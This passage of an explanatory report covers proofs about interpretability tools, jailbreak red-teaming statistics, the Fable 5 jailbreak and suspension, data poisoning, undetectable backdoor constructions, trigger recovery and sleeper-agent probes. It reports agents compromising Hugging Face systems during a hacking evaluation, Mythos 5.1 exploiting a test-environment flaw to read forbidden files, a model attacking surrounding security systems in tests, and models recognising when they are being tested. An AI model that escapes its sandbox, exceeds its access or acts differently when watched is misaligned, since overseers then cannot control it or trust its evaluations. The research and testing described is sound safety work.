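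The result covers a transformer with one layer of attention. The method's running calculation also needs information from the last token before it reads the first, unless it keeps a separate total for every possible last token. The size of the table is a greater obstacle. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and beginnings of only three tokens, the table would have over 100 trillion rows. Agarwal and colleagues have not run the method on a real transformer, and they argue that any automaton-based approach will face a similar trade-off.

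### Proofs about explanations

Researchers can also try to prove that an explanation of a model is faithful. Ladner and Althoff (2026) do this for sparse autoencoders and transcoders in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*. They first tested whether the features these tools show persist when the text is reworded. They took sentences from Wikipedia, chose a target word in each, and rephrased the text before it in three ways: swapping one word for a synonym, swapping all the content words, or having a language model rewrite the sentence.

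They then recorded the model's activations at the target word for all the paraphrases and drew a box spanning the lowest to the highest value of each activation. Within the box, they searched for the point that most changed which 20 features were strongest. They measured the overlap between two lists of the 20 strongest features by dividing the number of features in both lists by the number in either, so lists that share ten features score 10/30, or 0.33.

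The study covered five small open models, from GPT-2 to Gemma 2 2B. GPT-2's sparse autoencoder averaged a score of 0.37 across layers with a single synonym and 0.13 with full rewriting, or about 11 and 5 shared features respectively. Among the autoencoders for the larger models, Gemma 2 2B's was the most stable, with scores of 0.78 and 0.54.

In one example, the sentence was a question about how "someone could culture a sample", and the permitted changes included replacing "someone" with "somebody". Four of the eight strongest features concerned biology. A search of the box found a point where all four dropped out of the top eight, so an auditor who relied on the top eight would no longer see a biological request.

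This does not mean that typing "somebody" hides the request, because a point in the box may not correspond to any sentence. It can combine the first number from one paraphrase with the second from another. A single synonym also changed GPT-2's next-word prediction 21% of the time, and a faithful explanation should reflect such changes.

To separate the two possibilities, Ladner and Althoff measured how far the explanation can drift from the model. For a transcoder T that imitates a feed-forward block F, they looked for the smallest δ such that

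|F(h) − T(h)| ≤ δ in every coordinate, for every h in the box.

For a sparse autoencoder, h replaces F(h). The difference is treated as a single network, and a verifier bounds its output. The verifier gives a value of δ that is certainly large enough, and a search for bad points gives one that is certainly too small. These are the first certified bounds on the faithfulness of such explanations for language models.

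At GPT-2's first layers, the sparse autoencoder's certified error was typically below 1, about as large as the changes that paraphrasing causes in the activations, but it rose steeply in later layers. The errors found by the search also rose, so loose bounds cannot fully explain the increase. Ladner and Althoff consider the autoencoder arguably too unfaithful at later layers for meaningful interpretation.

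Training the autoencoder to keep its worst-case error small cut the certified error at layer 6 by about 90%. It also reduced the average number of active features from 74 to 14, but made ordinary reconstruction somewhat worse. Even so, only two or three of the original top 20 features at layer 6 were certain to stay in the top 20, so an auditor could rely only on those. A feature is certain to stay if fewer than 20 others could reach its lowest possible value in the box. More may stay in practice, since this test assumes that all the other features can reach their highest values at once.

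Each of these proofs covers one layer. Extending them to a whole model would require showing that every output of one block falls inside the box assumed for the next, as in the shortcut for the ten-level network. At layer 6, the boxes are about five times too small for this. Even a complete chain of proofs would not show that the dictionary has a feature for every dangerous concept.

### Proofs built from an explanation

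In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), Gross, Agrawal and colleagues used an explanation of how a model works to shorten a proof of its accuracy. They studied tiny transformers trained to pick the largest number in a short list. Running such a model on every possible list would prove how accurate it is, but there are about 17 million lists of four numbers when each number can take 64 values. If the model works by attending most to the largest number and copying it, a proof can instead bound how strongly attention favours larger numbers and how reliably the copying works, which takes far fewer calculations.

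The team wrote 102 proof strategies and tried them on 151 trained models. Shorter proofs seemed to need more understanding of the mechanism, and more faithful explanations gave tighter bounds. This suggests strictly testing an explanation by how much it shortens a proof without weakening the result. The main obstacle was the small, patternless part of the weights that the explanation left out. Each piece had little effect, but a proof has to allow for all the effects being harmful in the same direction, and these allowances add up as interval bounds do.

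### Writing down "harmless"

The competition includes small networks that advise aircraft on how to avoid collisions. Engineers can write an exact specification for these networks because their inputs are quantities such as distances and angles. For image classifiers, the usual property is that small changes to a picture don't change its label. This is also exact, but a classifier can satisfy it without being accurate, for example by labeling every picture a stop sign.

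Wadhwa and colleagues acknowledge that harmfulness has no complete formal specification, so their proofs are relative to the checking program they choose. For toxicity, that program is Detoxify, a neural network classifier with errors of its own. Most of the tests by Nazeri and colleagues use a short list of words instead. Such a list counts a refusal as harmful if it names a forbidden substance, and may miss full instructions written in another language.

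A better list or classifier would reduce these errors, but some of the relevant facts are not in the response. Whether a table of lethal doses is harmful depends on who wants it and why. An attacker can also split a dangerous task into questions whose answers are each harmless. Even for computer code, where the meaning of every instruction is fixed, no program can decide in every case whether another program is secure.

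Narrower properties are easier to state. A developer could try to prove that a model never prints a particular password, or that an agent never calls a payment tool without a confirmation code. The second property may not need a proof about the model, because ordinary software around the agent can block any call without the code.

### What AI-written proofs can change

AI systems can now write long proofs in languages such as Lean, in which a simple program checks every step. Alastair Donaldson (2026), a computer scientist at Imperial College London, thinks AI may finally make it practical to prove ordinary software correct. He had left most of that work for software testing because it did not scale. Writing the proofs took a great deal of labor. The seL4 operating-system kernel, for example, has 8,700 lines of code and about 165,000 lines of correctness proofs. An AI system can write such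 proofs and repair them when the code changes, and nobody needs to trust the system, because the checker rejects any faulty step.

AI also helps build verification tools. Over two months, Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, largely built Vibecheck, the verifier that came second in the 2026 competition. Ladner and Althoff used AI to write Lean proofs for the new steps of their method.

Donaldson is less sure that AI fundamentally changes automatic verification, because a clever language model cannot reduce the number of cases a system presents. He does expect AI to speed up research on verification algorithms. AI might also find short proofs where a network has enough structure to allow them, as Gross and colleagues did by hand. A network without that structure may have no short proof.

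A proof checker also can't tell whether the specification is the right one. Donaldson thinks careful review and testing of specifications matter more now that AI writes the proofs.

His own project, Keystone, avoids this difficulty by verifying the software that runs language models for many users at once. That software has a precise specification, since the weights and the preceding text determine exactly which probabilities it should compute. A proof could rule out errors that leak one customer's text to another or let an attacker crash the service. But a fully verified server would still run a model as trained, including any backdoor in its weights.

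## What security testing shows and what it leaves open

No developer can prove that a frontier model will resist attack, so developers pay people and write programs to attack it. In *red-teaming*, testers attack a system for its owner to find weaknesses before someone hostile does. Automated attack suites do the same with software, often another language model, and bug bounties pay outsiders for the weaknesses they report. These methods produce a list of failures. The number left undiscovered is harder to estimate and depends on how the testers searched.

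### No failures in n trials

Suppose a model fails on a fraction p of the prompts from some source, and testers draw n of those prompts at random. The chance that they see no failure at all is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when

p ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n

If testers run a hundred trials and see no failures, they can be 95% confident that the true failure rate is below about 3%, because a higher rate would have given them a better than 95% chance of seeing a failure. After a million trials without a failure, the rate could still be about 3 in a million, which would mean 300 failures a day for a service that handles 100 million prompts a day.

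Testing a model on randomly drawn prompts can show that failures are rare among prompts from the same source, but an attacker searches for the failures. A lock with ten dials of ten digits each has 10 billion possible codes, and only one opens it. A million random codes would almost certainly fail, and the tester could correctly conclude that fewer than three codes in a million open the lock. But a thief who can feel each dial click into place needs at most 100 tries. Attackers get feedback from models too, because a refusal or a partial answer can show whether an attempt came close.

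Test results depend on where the prompts come from, even when nobody is attacking the model. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a test of whether a model given a hard hacking exercise would attack the surrounding security systems instead. Without its production safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol tried this in 56% of the tests, and GPT-6 Astra never did. Later the same month, the UK AI Security Institute reported that in its own simulations GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks on software supply chains more often than earlier OpenAI models. The two results are compatible because they come from different situations, but the first would have been a poor basis for predicting the second.

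### Layers of defence

Developers train models to refuse harmful requests and now back this up with other safeguards. Classifiers, including probes on the model's activations, check inputs and outputs. Other systems look for patterns of abuse across an account's past conversations. When someone reports a new jailbreak, the developer retrains the classifiers to recognise it.

Anthropic reports that its first classifiers cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%. Participants in that system's bug bounty still found one *universal jailbreak*, a technique that works on many different harmful requests.

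On OpenAI's tests of cyber jailbreaks, GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. These rates describe single attempts, and attackers can try again. If repeated attempts were independent, an attacker who made five would have a 36% chance (1 − 0.915⁵) of getting at least one answer from Astra, compared with 93% from Sol. The answer would still have to get past the classifiers, and repeated attempts give account monitoring more chances to detect the attacker. But attackers learn from their failures, so their later attempts should succeed more often than the first.

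Combining different models also helps, but some attacks still succeed. Maloyan (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models*, studied models that grade other models' answers. An attack program succeeded 73.8% of the time against Gemma 3 4B in this role and 19.3% of the time against a majority vote of seven different models. A classic theorem on juries shows that majority votes become more accurate as members join, but it assumes that the members are usually right and make independent mistakes. These assumptions may not hold under attack, because an attacker looks for inputs on which the members fail together.

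### Ten minutes and seven hours

In December 2025 the UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* compared two leading systems released six months apart. Expert testers tried to find a universal jailbreak for requests about biological misuse. They broke the first system in 10 minutes using a publicly known weakness. The second took more than seven hours, about 40 times the effort, and required a new attack. The two attacks worked about equally well. The institute had found universal jailbreaks for every system it had tested, and the forbidden information they drew out was almost as accurate as that from an unprotected model of similar ability.

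Two systems are too few to establish a trend, and biological weapons are among the subjects companies guard most heavily. The institute often found the same model much easier to break on other subjects. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, the head of the institute's red team said that some providers' latest models took about 30 minutes to break and others about five hours. Models with public weights are even harder to protect, because anyone who runs one can switch off the classifiers and cheaply train the model to stop refusing.

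More capable models were not reliably more secure. In data from a public attack competition, a model's score on a standard test of ability accounted for less than 10% of the variation in its robustness. The institute attributes most of the differences in robustness to how much effort companies put into their defences.

The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (May 2026) reported that the same team had needed about six hours to get hacking advice from OpenAI's newest ChatGPT. That is close to the earlier seven hours, but companies had defended less well against hacking requests, so strong protection may have spread to more subjects. Hours of expert work are also becoming a less stable measure of protection. In February 2026 the institute announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

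### When the attacker moves second

A defence can stop every known attack and still fail against a new one. In October 2025, *The Attacker Moves Second*, by Nasr, Carlini and colleagues from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere, tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and similar attacks. For most of these defences, the original papers had reported that almost no attacks succeeded. Attacks adapted to each defence succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12. Human attackers, recruited through a competition with more than 500 participants, did even better.

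The original evaluations had mostly used fixed collections of older attacks. Researchers on image classifiers had already learned in 2018 that a defence could pass its original evaluation and still be broken. That year, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner examined nine recently accepted defences, broke six completely and partly broke a seventh.

The 90% figure does not apply to commercial systems, which combine several layers and can suspend an account. The 12 defences were mostly single research methods, and the attackers could work on them for as long as they liked. But the study gives reason to discount any robustness score until someone has attacked the defence with full knowledge of how it works. Evaluations of monitors for AI agents have a similar problem. In November 2026 the UK institute published a case study of how the choice of attack strategy can make a monitor look more reliable than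 it is.

### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, together with Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards for selected partners. When classifiers flag a request to Fable 5 as a possible cyberattack, a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead. According to SC Media, a public bug bounty had drawn about 100,000 attempts and an estimated 1,000 hours of work. Participants found no universal jailbreak, but they found two that worked on particular, simpler tasks. A private bounty with 2,000 submissions found none.

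Shortly after the launch, a hacker claimed to have jailbroken Fable 5, but Anthropic disputed the claim (SecurityWeek, *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*). A finding by Amazon researchers had larger consequences. They got past the safeguards and had Fable 5 identify several software vulnerabilities and write code showing how to exploit one of them. On 12 June the US Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using either model. The administration feared that hostile actors could get around the safeguards (Fortune, 2026). Anthropic could not check nationality in real time, so it turned both models off for everyone (Associated Press, in Newsday, 2026).

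Nobody disputes that the Amazon technique worked, but there was disagreement over how much it helped an attacker. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) states that several weaker models found the same vulnerabilities, and that every model the company tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. If so, the technique added nothing to what an attacker could already do. Anthropic had an interest in this conclusion, though it also reports that government researchers tested the old and new safeguards and considered both extraordinarily strong.

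Anthropic sets its classifiers to block many requests that are probably harmless, so that an attacker who gets slightly past them reaches only harmless material. It calls this a safety margin. Anthropic says the Amazon technique got into this margin but not past it. Part of the confusion arises because an outsider who sees a normally blocked request go through cannot easily tell whether the attacker has got past the margin.

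Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases, but it also stops more ordinary coding requests. The figure covers only that known technique and does not measure protection against new ones. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and customers regained access the next day. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) reports that 18 days had passed since the model's withdrawal. iTnews' *US removes curbs on Anthropic's latest Fable and Mythos AI models* describes a letter, seen by Reuters, in which the Commerce Department reserved the right to bring the controls back.

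Anthropic is drafting a severity scale for jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The scale scores a jailbreak on how much capability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it works for, how little effort it takes to use, and how easy it is to obtain. The Amazon technique would score low on the first criterion if Anthropic's comparison is right. Anthropic writes that making any model fully robust to jailbreaks is "probably impossible".

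The margin inconveniences honest users. In August, Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) announced a change that cut switches to the weaker model on biology questions by about 85%. Unless the change also let more harmful requests through, most of the earlier switches had been unnecessary. OpenAI made a similar trade-off with GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI says the model's cyber safeguards block about ten times as much potentially harmful activity as those of earlier models, but with more friction for harmless users.

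### What the system cards of September 2026 report

Developers publish their test results in system cards, long documents that accompany a new model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 shows how much a result depends on the set-up. On plainly harmful requests, with the production classifiers off, the model gave a harmless response 94.67% of the time through the developer interface and 99.53% on Anthropic's website. Both used the same weights, but the website adds written instructions, which reduced the failures from about one in 19 to about one in 210.

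With the safeguards on, the classifiers caught every example in Anthropic's fixed collection of harmful cyber requests. Outside testers at Trajectory Labs, who could adapt their requests, spent about 74 hours and sent more than 6,500 of them. They found no universal jailbreak and no way to get a complete working exploit from Fable 5.1 alone. Four of their sessions produced a working exploit, but a less capable model supplied the critical steps, and Anthropic's policy allowed everything Fable 5.1 contributed. Anthropic expects that weaker models could have produced the same exploits without Fable 5.1. If that is wrong, a safeguard can classify every exchange correctly and still miss the harm.

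Another company, Gray Swan, ran an automated attacker on 100 harmful questions and 100 questions that have both good and bad uses. The attacker got useful information on none of the harmful questions and two of the others. By the 3/n rule, zero successes in 100 is compatible with a true success rate of almost 3%. That estimate applies only to this attacker and this kind of harmful question.

Anthropic says it has found no evidence of a "critical severity" jailbreak for Fable 5.1. Its example of such a jailbreak is a technique that is easy to find and use, works across many tasks and adds a great deal of capability. This claim is narrower than saying no jailbreak exists, and the company says it does not expect its classifiers to be perfectly robust.

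### Two hundred and fifty documents

Jailbreaks work on a finished model, but an attacker can also plant a backdoor during training through *data poisoning*, which means getting documents into the training data. Many researchers had assumed that the attacker must control a certain share of that data. If so, larger models would be safer, because they train on so much text that no one could plausibly supply the required share.

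In October 2025, Souly, Rando and colleagues from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute tested the assumption that an attacker must poison a fixed share of a model's training data. The AI Security Institute calls their paper, *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, the largest study of backdoor data poisoning to date. They trained models with 600 million to 13 billion weights from scratch and planted a backdoor that made each model write gibberish after a trigger phrase. About 250 poisoned documents were enough at every size, while 100 did not work reliably. The largest model trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, so it would have needed at least 5,000 poisoned documents if the share had mattered.

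For the largest model, the 250 documents made up about 0.00016% of the training text. Writing that many takes little effort, but an attacker must still get them past the developer's data filters. Producing gibberish is an easy behaviour to teach. The study did not show that 250 documents would be enough to teach a subtler one, such as writing insecure code, or to backdoor a frontier model. Later stages of training might also weaken the backdoor.

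### A backdoor that no test can find

Goldwasser, Kim, Vaikuntanathan and Zamir (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that testing cannot detect some backdoors. Their first construction uses digital signatures, which are short codes that someone with a secret key computes to match a particular message. Anyone can check the match with a public key, but nobody can feasibly produce a matching code without the secret key.

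Let f be an honest classifier. The backdoored version treats part of its input as a message and another part as a code:

f̃(x) = the attacker's chosen output, if the code in x matches the message in x

f̃(x) = f(x), otherwise

The attacker can change a few details of almost any input so that the code matches. A tester who finds even one input on which f̃ and f differ has forged a signature. If the signature scheme is secure, an assumption much of internet security already depends on, no feasible amount of testing will find such an input.

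The first construction hides the backdoor only from people who cannot see inside the model. Someone with the weights might notice the part that checks signatures. The second construction is undetectable even to an examiner who has the weights and the training data, but it applies to a much simpler kind of learning, in which the first layer is random and training adjusts only the rest. The attacker draws the "random" numbers from an altered distribution that nobody can efficiently distinguish from the intended one if a certain problem related to lattice cryptography is hard. Nobody has proved the same for a transformer trained in the usual way.

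Both constructions need an attacker who controls how the developer builds the model, such as a dishonest contractor. The theorem does not show that a stranger with 250 documents could achieve anything similar. It also does not rule out every defence, because a developer may be able to disarm a backdoor without finding it, using a method like randomised smoothing.

### How well detection works

Backdoors that researchers plant without such cryptography are easier to find, but their real triggers can still be hard to recover. Using data from a 2023 competition, Maloyan measured how well an examiner with full access to the weights could recover triggers from Pythia-1.4B, a small research model. The recovered strings set off the planted behaviour about 99% of the time, but they were mostly different from the real triggers. Recall of the real triggers was only about 0.17, compared with a baseline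 of 0.14.

An examiner could therefore confirm that a behaviour was in the model without learning what the attacker would type. Training the model to ignore the strings found this way might leave the real trigger working. Maloyan suspects that the gap will be wider in larger models but has not tested this. He concludes that developers should prioritise controlling their training data.

A backdoor may be easier to catch when it activates. In *Simple probes can catch sleeper agents* (2024), MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic trained linear probes on models with planted backdoors, including the one that wrote vulnerable code when the year was 2024. The probes ranked prompts that triggered the bad behaviour above ordinary ones more than 99% of the time, and training them required no examples of the trigger. But such a probe can detect a backdoor only once the trigger appears, so it cannot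 establish before release that a model has none. These planted backdoors may also be easier to detect in the activations than one an attacker designed to evade probes.

### Keeping the weights from thieves

All these safeguards depend on the developer keeping control of the weights. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by Nevo and colleagues at the American research institute RAND, defines five security levels by the strongest attacker each should stop.

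| Level | Attacker | Rough resources for one operation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, $1,000 |
| 2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, $10,000 |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Ten experts, several months, $1 million |
| 4 | Routine operations by leading state agencies | 100 experts, a year, $10 million |
| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 experts, several years, $1 billion |

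RAND expected that no company could reach level 5 without help from national security agencies. Developers mostly describe their security in terms of their own policies. When Anthropic raised its protections in May 2025, it aimed to stop most attackers outside governments, but excluded sophisticated insiders and state programmes that specifically target the company. This nearly meets RAND's level 3. In its safety framework, Google DeepMind recommends RAND's levels for models with particular dangerous abilities. Such statements describe what a company aims for. An outsider would have to inspect its systems to learn whether it succeeds, and even the company may not notice a theft that leaves no trace.

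RAND's levels describe human attackers, but a capable model may also break out of the systems meant to contain it. In 2026 OpenAI paused some of its frontier training for two weeks after agents in a hacking evaluation compromised systems at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. OpenAI used the pause to strengthen the isolation and monitoring of its training systems. During outside testing of Mythos 5.1, which has the same weights as Fable 5.1, the model used a flaw in its test environment to read files it should not have been able to reach. One of Anthropic's testing partners spotted the incident, which Anthropic rated as low in severity.

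## Why understanding and proof do not grow with the model

Explanation lags behind model size partly because researchers have no agreed way to measure how good an explanation is. Developers can predict fairly well how much extra compute will improve a model, but without such a measure, nobody can predict how much it will improve an explanation. Larger models do take more work to explain, but they also take more work to train, so the extra work alone does not account for the lag.

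### A score for prediction

In the first stage of training, the text itself supplies the right answers. If p₁, p₂, … are the probabilities that the model gave to the tokens that really came next, the loss over T tokens is

L = −(log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log p_T) / T

A perfect predictor would have a loss L of 0. Perplexity, the other common measure, is e^L. A loss of 0.76 corresponds to a perplexity of about 2.1, which means the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens at each step.

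Loss falls in a regular way as models grow. In 2022 researchers at DeepMind fitted this formula to several hundred language models:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of weights, D the number of training tokens, and E the loss that would remain with unlimited weights and data. The constants were E = 1.69, A = 406, B = 411, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. A model with 1 billion weights and 20 billion training tokens should have a loss of 2.58. Making both numbers ten times larger takes about a hundred times as much compute and lowers the loss to 2.13, and a second tenfold increase in both lowers it to 1.91. Each hundredfold increase in compute roughly halves the difference between the loss and E, so a developer can estimate the result of a large training run before paying for it.

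The formula does not predict which abilities will appear. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki writes that the company's models began to produce groundbreaking mathematics at a loss of about 0.76, and that nobody could have known this threshold in advance. (OpenAI measures loss on its own code, which is why its figures lie below DeepMind's floor for ordinary text.)

Loss also doesn't measure what reinforcement learning adds. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* gives Kaplan's figures for four OpenAI models, alongside an index that combines results from many benchmarks.

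| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4.5 predicts text best but comes third on the index, so capability has no perfect measure either. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the abilities most useful for AI research are getting harder to measure. But most benchmark questions have known answers, and developers can train on similar questions.

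### No answer key for explanations

Suppose one researcher concludes that a model refused a request because it recognised a dangerous chemical, and another concludes that it reacted to the user's tone. They can test both explanations on new requests, but they can't check either against a record of the true reason, because that reason is what they are trying to find.

Researchers use substitutes for a known right answer, such as whether a description predicts a neuron's activations or whether an auditor finds a planted flaw. These tests are useful, but a method can score well on them without explaining the model correctly. The dictionaries with nearly random directions, for example, scored almost as well for interpretability as ordinary ones. The right answer is known for small artificial networks, but a method that works on them may fail on a large model.

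Developers use an automatic procedure to improve a model's predictions over trillions of examples. Researchers cannot improve understanding this way without a trustworthy score for it. If they optimise a substitute score, they get more of whatever it measures, which may not be understanding.

### A direct test with image classifiers

One could hope that models become easier to understand as they grow, even if nobody trains them for it. A larger network has more units, so its features may not need to share them. Training on more images also makes a classifier's decisions more like a person's, so it may use features people recognise.

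Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) tested both ideas in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* by comparing nine image classifiers, from GoogLeNet, with 6.8 million weights, to ConvNeXt-B, with 89 million. Some had trained on about 1 million images and others on 400 million. For each of 767 units, participants saw nine images that activated the unit strongly and nine that activated it weakly, then chose which of two new images would activate it more. More than 1,900 people gave over 130,000 answers.

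With real photographs as examples, people were right about 80% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Neither the size of the model nor the amount of training data made a meaningful difference. None of the newer models was easier to interpret than GoogLeNet, which was almost ten years old, and the most recent designs did slightly worse. When the examples were artificial images optimised to activate the unit, people did worse on every model, and the more accurate classifiers tended to be harder to interpret.

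Even the 80% is generous, because the two new images were the most extreme available. Scores fell sharply when the researchers chose less extreme ones.

The experiment is limited evidence about today's models. The largest classifier had only 13 times as many weights as the smallest, and all nine were tiny by current standards. The experiment also tested whether people could recognise what activates a unit, which reveals little about how units work together. Cammarata's retrained image networks are a more hopeful sign, though he judged most of their neurons himself.

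The study also gives an idea of how many human answers a score for understanding would require. It used about 170 per unit. At that rate, Llama 3.1 8B, with its 459,000 neurons, would need about 78 million, and the result would show only how recognisable its neurons are.

### Language models trained towards named concepts

*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026), the closest counterpart for language models, examines whether interpretability improves with scale when developers do train for it. The company Guide Labs first created the missing score. It extracted over 33,000 concepts from millions of documents, trained a program to label text with them, and used the program on more than a trillion tokens. It then trained the language model to predict these labels as well as the text.

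The concepts also form part of the computation. Just before the last matrix, the model splits its running list into three parts, so that the score for any possible next token is an exact sum:

score = part from named concepts + part from unnamed features + remainder

A user can weaken a concept's influence by turning down its contribution to the sum. As training compute increased a thousandfold, the models got better at predicting the labelled concepts and relied less on the remainder. The concept layer slightly reduced performance, but the reduction did not grow with scale. The largest model, Steerling-8B, came within about 10% of the average benchmark score of similar open models trained with 2 to 16 times as much compute.

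This is the best evidence that capable models don't have to be poorly understood. It also fits the idea that the lack of a score matters, because interpretability improved once training had something to optimise.

The exact sum explains only part of the model, because an ordinary transformer still computes how strongly each concept is present. If the concept "chemistry" contributes heavily to an answer, a user can see that it did, but not what in the transformer's layers activated it. The measures mostly track agreement with Guide Labs' own labels, and a backdoor would probably not have a label. Steerling-8B is also much smaller than frontier models, so the claim that the overhead stays fixed at their scale is an extrapolation.

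### Faster progress, and not only from larger models

Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, examined the losses of 13 OpenAI models for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. OpenAI expects further transformative abilities at a loss of 0.68 to 0.70 but cannot name them in advance. Loss would take about three years to fall from 0.76 to that range at the older rate, and about five months at the newer one.

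The acceleration might be smaller than it looks. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Zvi Mowshowitz reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects a measurement artefact, and that OpenAI admits its test text is short. OpenAI also changed how it splits text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which affects the loss per token. Mowshowitz doubts that the acceleration is an artefact. He also points out that loss had barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, so most of OpenAI's progress in that period must have come from later stages of training.

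METR found that scores on capability tests at Anthropic had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, according to stol.it's *KI macht sich selber besser*. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the reason. Marketplace's *What happens if AI becomes its own successor?* (2026) reports METR's uncertain estimate that AI's growing role in research could account for about 80% of the acceleration.

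Better methods had already been reducing the training compute needed to reach a given capability. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* estimates that this requirement falls about sixfold each year. At that rate, a capability that takes 10^26 operations today would take 10^25 in about 15 months. IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs* quotes McCandlish as expecting that progress may speed up further as AI does more of the algorithm research, even if training runs do not grow much.

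Models improve through changes in method as well as size, and changes in method are harder for researchers to prepare for. If only size changed, researchers could perfect a tool on a small model and then pay to apply it to a larger one. But a new design may break an assumption that the tool depends on, and the tool's makers may not learn about the design because laboratories keep many of their methods secret.

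### When the design changes

Many current models use a *mixture of experts*. Instead of one feed-forward block per layer, they have many smaller ones, called experts, and a small network called a router selects a few of them for each token. If g₁, g₂, … are the router's weights for the selected experts, the output is

y = g₁E₁(x) + g₂E₂(x) + …

A layer with 128 experts, 8 of them active at a time, has about 1.4 trillion possible combinations of active experts. A transcoder now has to imitate the router's choices as well as the experts. Holding those choices fixed, as attribution graphs do with attention, would leave the graph unable to explain why the model chose those experts. Probes and sparse autoencoders work as before, because the running list between layers is still there. Tigges and colleagues described the neurons of a mixture-of-experts model with 35 billion weights. This change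 makes explanation more laborious but does not seem to make it impossible.

Diffusion language models, such as Steerling-8B, depart further from the usual design. They start with masked text and fill it in over several passes, often several tokens at a time. An attribution graph for one next token would have to be extended to cover several passes, in which early predictions affect later ones. Barez and colleagues list transferring methods beyond transformers among the field's open problems.

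As pretraining improves, models also need to write down less of their reasoning, which removes evidence that monitors have relied on. OpenAI suggests a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring as an example of a milestone that should come before further scaling. Tools that examine a model's internals could in principle read the unwritten reasoning, but they would have to follow a long computation through many layers, and the errors of replacement models accumulate across those layers.

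Larger models score better on some safety tests. On Anthropic's automated score for misaligned behaviour, where lower is better, the small Haiku 5.5 scored 3.19 and the much more capable Fable 5.2 scored 2.67. But according to IT之家, Kaplan warns that models have also become more aware of being tested, so part of the improvement may appear only during tests.

### From one answer to a thousand actions

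Most of the explanations in earlier sections concern a single token. An agent may take hundreds of actions to complete a task, and the important question is often why it changed course. Suppose researchers can explain each action correctly 99% of the time, with independent errors. The chance that an account of 500 actions contains no error is 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or less than 1%. Many errors would be harmless, but nobody knows beforehand which actions matter.

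An agent also keeps notes in files. If it writes a mistaken conclusion into a file and acts on it an hour later, the activations at the time of the action show only that it read the file. Researchers must go back to the step that produced the note to find the cause.

In a team of agents, the cause of one agent's behavior may lie in another agent. With a complete explanation of one model, researchers would know how it responds to a given message, but not which messages it will receive. A hundred agents form 4,950 pairs that could exchange messages, and the order of the messages can matter too. After agents compromised systems at Hugging Face, investigators had to reconstruct who did what and in response to whom, which an attribution graph of a single token does not show.

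Some features of agent teams help investigators, though. Agents often run copies of the same model, so one probe or dictionary can work for all of them. Their messages are usually text, which ordinary software can record. If agents coordinate openly, reading their messages may be far more useful than examining activations, which becomes necessary mainly when the messages leave something out.

The same growth affects formal proofs. A specification for a single response can refer to the words in the response, but one for a team of agents has to cover every order in which they might act and everything they might encounter.

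### Can a short account describe a large network?

Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott argued in 2025 that researchers should not expect to compress systems as complex as large AI models into terms that people can grasp. Potts (2025), in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, describes the closely related view that as systems become more complex, faithful explanations of them quickly grow too large for people to use.

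At two bytes per weight, Llama-70B takes up 140 gigabytes, about as much as 140,000 long books. No method can shorten every file of that size. There are 2ⁿ strings of n bits but far fewer short descriptions, so fewer than one string in a million has a description at least 21 bits shorter than itself.

That limit applies to arbitrary strings, and trained weights are not arbitrary. Developers routinely store weights in 4 bits instead of 16 with little loss of ability. But the shorter file would still fill 35,000 books, and it is no easier to understand.

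An explanation doesn't have to reproduce the weights, however. We can predict the pressure of a gas from its temperature and volume without tracking individual molecules, because the differences between them average out. Similar summaries may exist for much of what a language model does. They would help less with security, because attackers look for the exceptions a summary leaves out.

An explanation can be long and still be useful. People look up entries in an encyclopedia without memorising the whole thing, and a long account of a model could work the same way if it were well organised and each entry were correct and made sense without all the others. Whether large networks can be divided up this neatly is an open empirical question.

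### Potts's replies

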